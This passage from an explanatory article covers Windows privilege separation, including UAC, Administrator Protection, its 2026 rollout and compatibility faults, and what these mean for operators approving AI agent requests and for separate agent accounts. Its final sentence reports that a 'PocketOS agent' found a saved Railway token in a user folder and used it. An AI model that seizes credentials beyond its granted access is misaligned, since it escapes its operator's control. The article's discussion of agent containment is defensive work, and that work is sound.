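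The sample was small. By the Wilson interval, 31 out of 45 is compatible with a true rate from 54% to 80%, and 45 out of 45 with a rate above 92%. Both calculations assume a random sample of Windows users, but study volunteers are rarely a random sample. However, the result for accounts agrees with Johansson's figure of more than 90%.

*Malware Privilege Level vs. Infection Strength on Windows 7* (Thompson and Buedel, 2017) cites the 2010 result as a reason to test whether malware does more harm from an administrator account. The project studied malware, so it doesn't show whether people had become better at answering prompts.

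The study is weak evidence about operators of AI agents, for several reasons:

- Many operators are professionals who already know what administrator rights can do. They may still approve too much, but probably not out of ignorance.
- A UAC prompt often follows something the person has just done, such as opening an installer. An agent's request may arrive while the operator is doing something else, so the operator has less context for judging it.
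- An agent can make far more requests than an ordinary Windows user sees. Claude Code users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, but that rate isn't comparable with the 69%, because it counts prompts and the 69% counts people.

The default account's influence is more likely to apply to operators too. An operator in a hurry may keep whatever access the setup program grants, and if so, a safe default would protect more people than a warning.

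### Administrator Protection: a hidden second account

Administrator Protection, a feature of Windows 11, replaces the shared profile. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026), an administrator signs in with limited rights only. When a program needs more, Windows asks the person to confirm their identity with Windows Hello, the sign-in system that accepts a PIN, fingerprint or face. Windows then uses a hidden administrator account, which it creates and manages, to make an administrator token for that program. It destroys the token when the program closes. Windows does not elevate programs automatically, so each administrative task needs a new approval.

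| Arrangement | What the person does to elevate a program | Profile the elevated program uses |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator account before UAC | Nothing | The person's own |
| Administrator account with UAC | Usually clicks Yes | The person's own |
| Standard account with UAC | Enters an administrator's credentials | The other administrator's |
| Administrator Protection | Confirms with Windows Hello | The hidden account's |

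In the backup example, the elevated tool would look for its settings in the hidden account's profile. The malware can't write there, so changing the person's own profile no longer helps it, and it ends up with {U}. The person gets much of the protection of a separate administrator account without remembering another password or switching accounts.

But the approval still covers a whole program instead of one action. If a developer approves a PowerShell window, every command run in it has administrator rights until the window closes. A coding agent started from the window would have them too. The phone approvals that Ganesan proposes are narrower, because the person signs one exact action.

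Administrator Protection also can't detect when a person approves the wrong program. A malicious installer gets the same rights whether the person approves it with a fingerprint or by clicking Yes.

### What outside reviewers found

James Forshaw of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, examined Administrator Protection before its general release. The team's *Windows Administrator Protection* calls it a "third UAC mechanism" because it uses UAC's infrastructure and code with some changes. Microsoft had not designed the older code to defend a strict boundary, and Forshaw found that combinations of normal Windows behavior could let an ordinary program get around the new separation. One problem came from how Windows set up a new session for the hidden account each time the person approved a program.

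Microsoft fixed the flaws reported in the review before the official rollout, according to Security Arsenal, a security company. Other flaws may remain.

Microsoft also claims less for the feature than it once did. Before the preview, it called the hidden account and its profile a "new security boundary" in a post for developers. Brink's tutorial still has an older passage promising fixes for any reported security bugs, but its text for the August 2026 release says that Administrator Protection "isn't classified as a formal security boundary". An operator should therefore treat the feature as a strong obstacle on a machine that runs untrusted programs, and keep the most valuable admin keys on another device.

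### Release in 2026 and compatibility problems

Microsoft included Administrator Protection in an optional update in October 2025, but switched it off from 1 December because some applications didn't work with it. According to IlSoftware.it, the decision was not directly connected to Forshaw's findings. In March 2026, Microsoft said in *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)* that it was turning the feature back on for testers.

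The general release began in August with another optional update, KB5120998, and later monthly updates brought the feature to all devices, according to IT-Administrator's *Administratorschutz in Windows 11 aktivieren*. The feature is off by default. Microsoft supports it on the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows 11, but not yet on Windows Server or on its cloud-hosted desktops. Microsoft's security baselines, its recommended settings for organizations, turn the feature on, so a company that applies them could enable it without separately deciding to.

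In Brink's forum thread, two people reported that the August update had turned the feature on without asking, and both switched it off. One of their computers ran Windows Home, so a company's baseline is an unlikely explanation. These are only two reports, and they conflict with Microsoft's stated default.

The compatibility problems come mostly from software written for the old arrangement. For example, an installer that runs with administrator rights might save a program's settings in the hidden account's profile. When the person later opens the program normally, it looks for the settings in the person's own profile and doesn't find them. Microsoft says that applications that depend on permanent administrator rights, or on access to the elevated profile, may need changes. In 2005, Chen and colleagues were studying applications' dependence on permanent administrator rights.

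Remote Desktop, which lets someone use one computer from another, had a more serious fault. In October 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that people without administrator rights might be unable to connect to a computer with Administrator Protection on, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软承认部分 Win11 设备不兼容 10 月更新，导致远程桌面连接故障* reports. Microsoft's workaround was to turn Administrator Protection off while it worked on a fix. The fault therefore affected people who were already following least privilege, and the workaround removed the protection from the administrators of the same computer.

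When companies combined Administrator Protection with the security baseline, it also caused errors in group policy, the system they use to manage settings on many computers. An October update fixed those errors. IT-Administrator recommends trying the feature with a small group before turning it on across a company.

### Prompts, old software and switching accounts

UAC's automatic elevation in Windows 7 reduced the number of prompts but weakened security. Administrator Protection removes automatic elevation, which may make people approve requests more often. It also requires Windows Hello, which makes each approval more deliberate.

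Badly adapted software adds unnecessary prompts. Users in Brink's thread said that services from AMD and Logitech requested administrator rights at every sign-in, and one reported the same of Intel's graphics app. A person who has to approve three requests every morning learns that approving them is normal, and may not notice a fourth from malware. The better remedy is for the vendor to change the service so that it doesn't need approval at every sign-in.

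A person can approve a request for administrator rights and still be unable to finish the task. Windows Latest's *KB5074105* (2026) describes a January 2026 update that added a UAC prompt to the Storage settings page. Microsoft said it added the prompt intentionally, to help keep unauthorized users away from system files. After the tester approved the prompt, the page for deleting temporary files no longer listed old Windows Update files, but Disk Cleanup, an older tool, found 380 MB of them when run with administrator rights. Windows Latest concluded that the settings page was still scanning without those rights. A developer who adds an approval step therefore has to check that every part of the task receives the approved rights.

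Separate accounts avoid some of these faults, but switching between them takes time. Before UAC, someone with a standard account had to log off or find RunAs even for a small change. The credential prompt reduced this to entering a password, and Administrator Protection reduced it to a fingerprint or PIN. A person who has to switch accounts several times a day has good reason to stay in the administrator account, so quick switching helps make the separation work.

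The forum reports don't show how many people turn the new protection off. People with problems are more likely to post, and one user in the thread planned to leave it on unless it broke something. Brink advised waiting until the feature was "fully baked".

### Accounts for AI agents on Windows

Under Administrator Protection, an agent that runs under the user's account can still reach everything the user can reach without elevation. Microsoft has also developed separate Windows accounts for agents. In a preview for testers in late 2025, each agent ran under its own account with limited rights and in a separate session, while the user continued to work. The feature was off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, and it then applied to everyone who used the computer.

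At first, an agent in the preview could read and write files in six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Microsoft then required the user to allow access to them. It also set a design goal that agents should record their activities and that Windows should be able to check those records against a tamper-evident log. Such a log would be more useful than the editable transcripts of today's coding agents if the agent's account couldn't change it.

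In *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*, Noureen (2026) reported in November that Microsoft was adding security, identity and AI governance features to Windows.

A separate account lets an operator give the agent different file permissions from the user's, which neither UAC nor Administrator Protection does. But if a developer has saved a Railway token in Documents and lets the agent read that folder, the agent can still find and use the token, as the PocketOS agent did.
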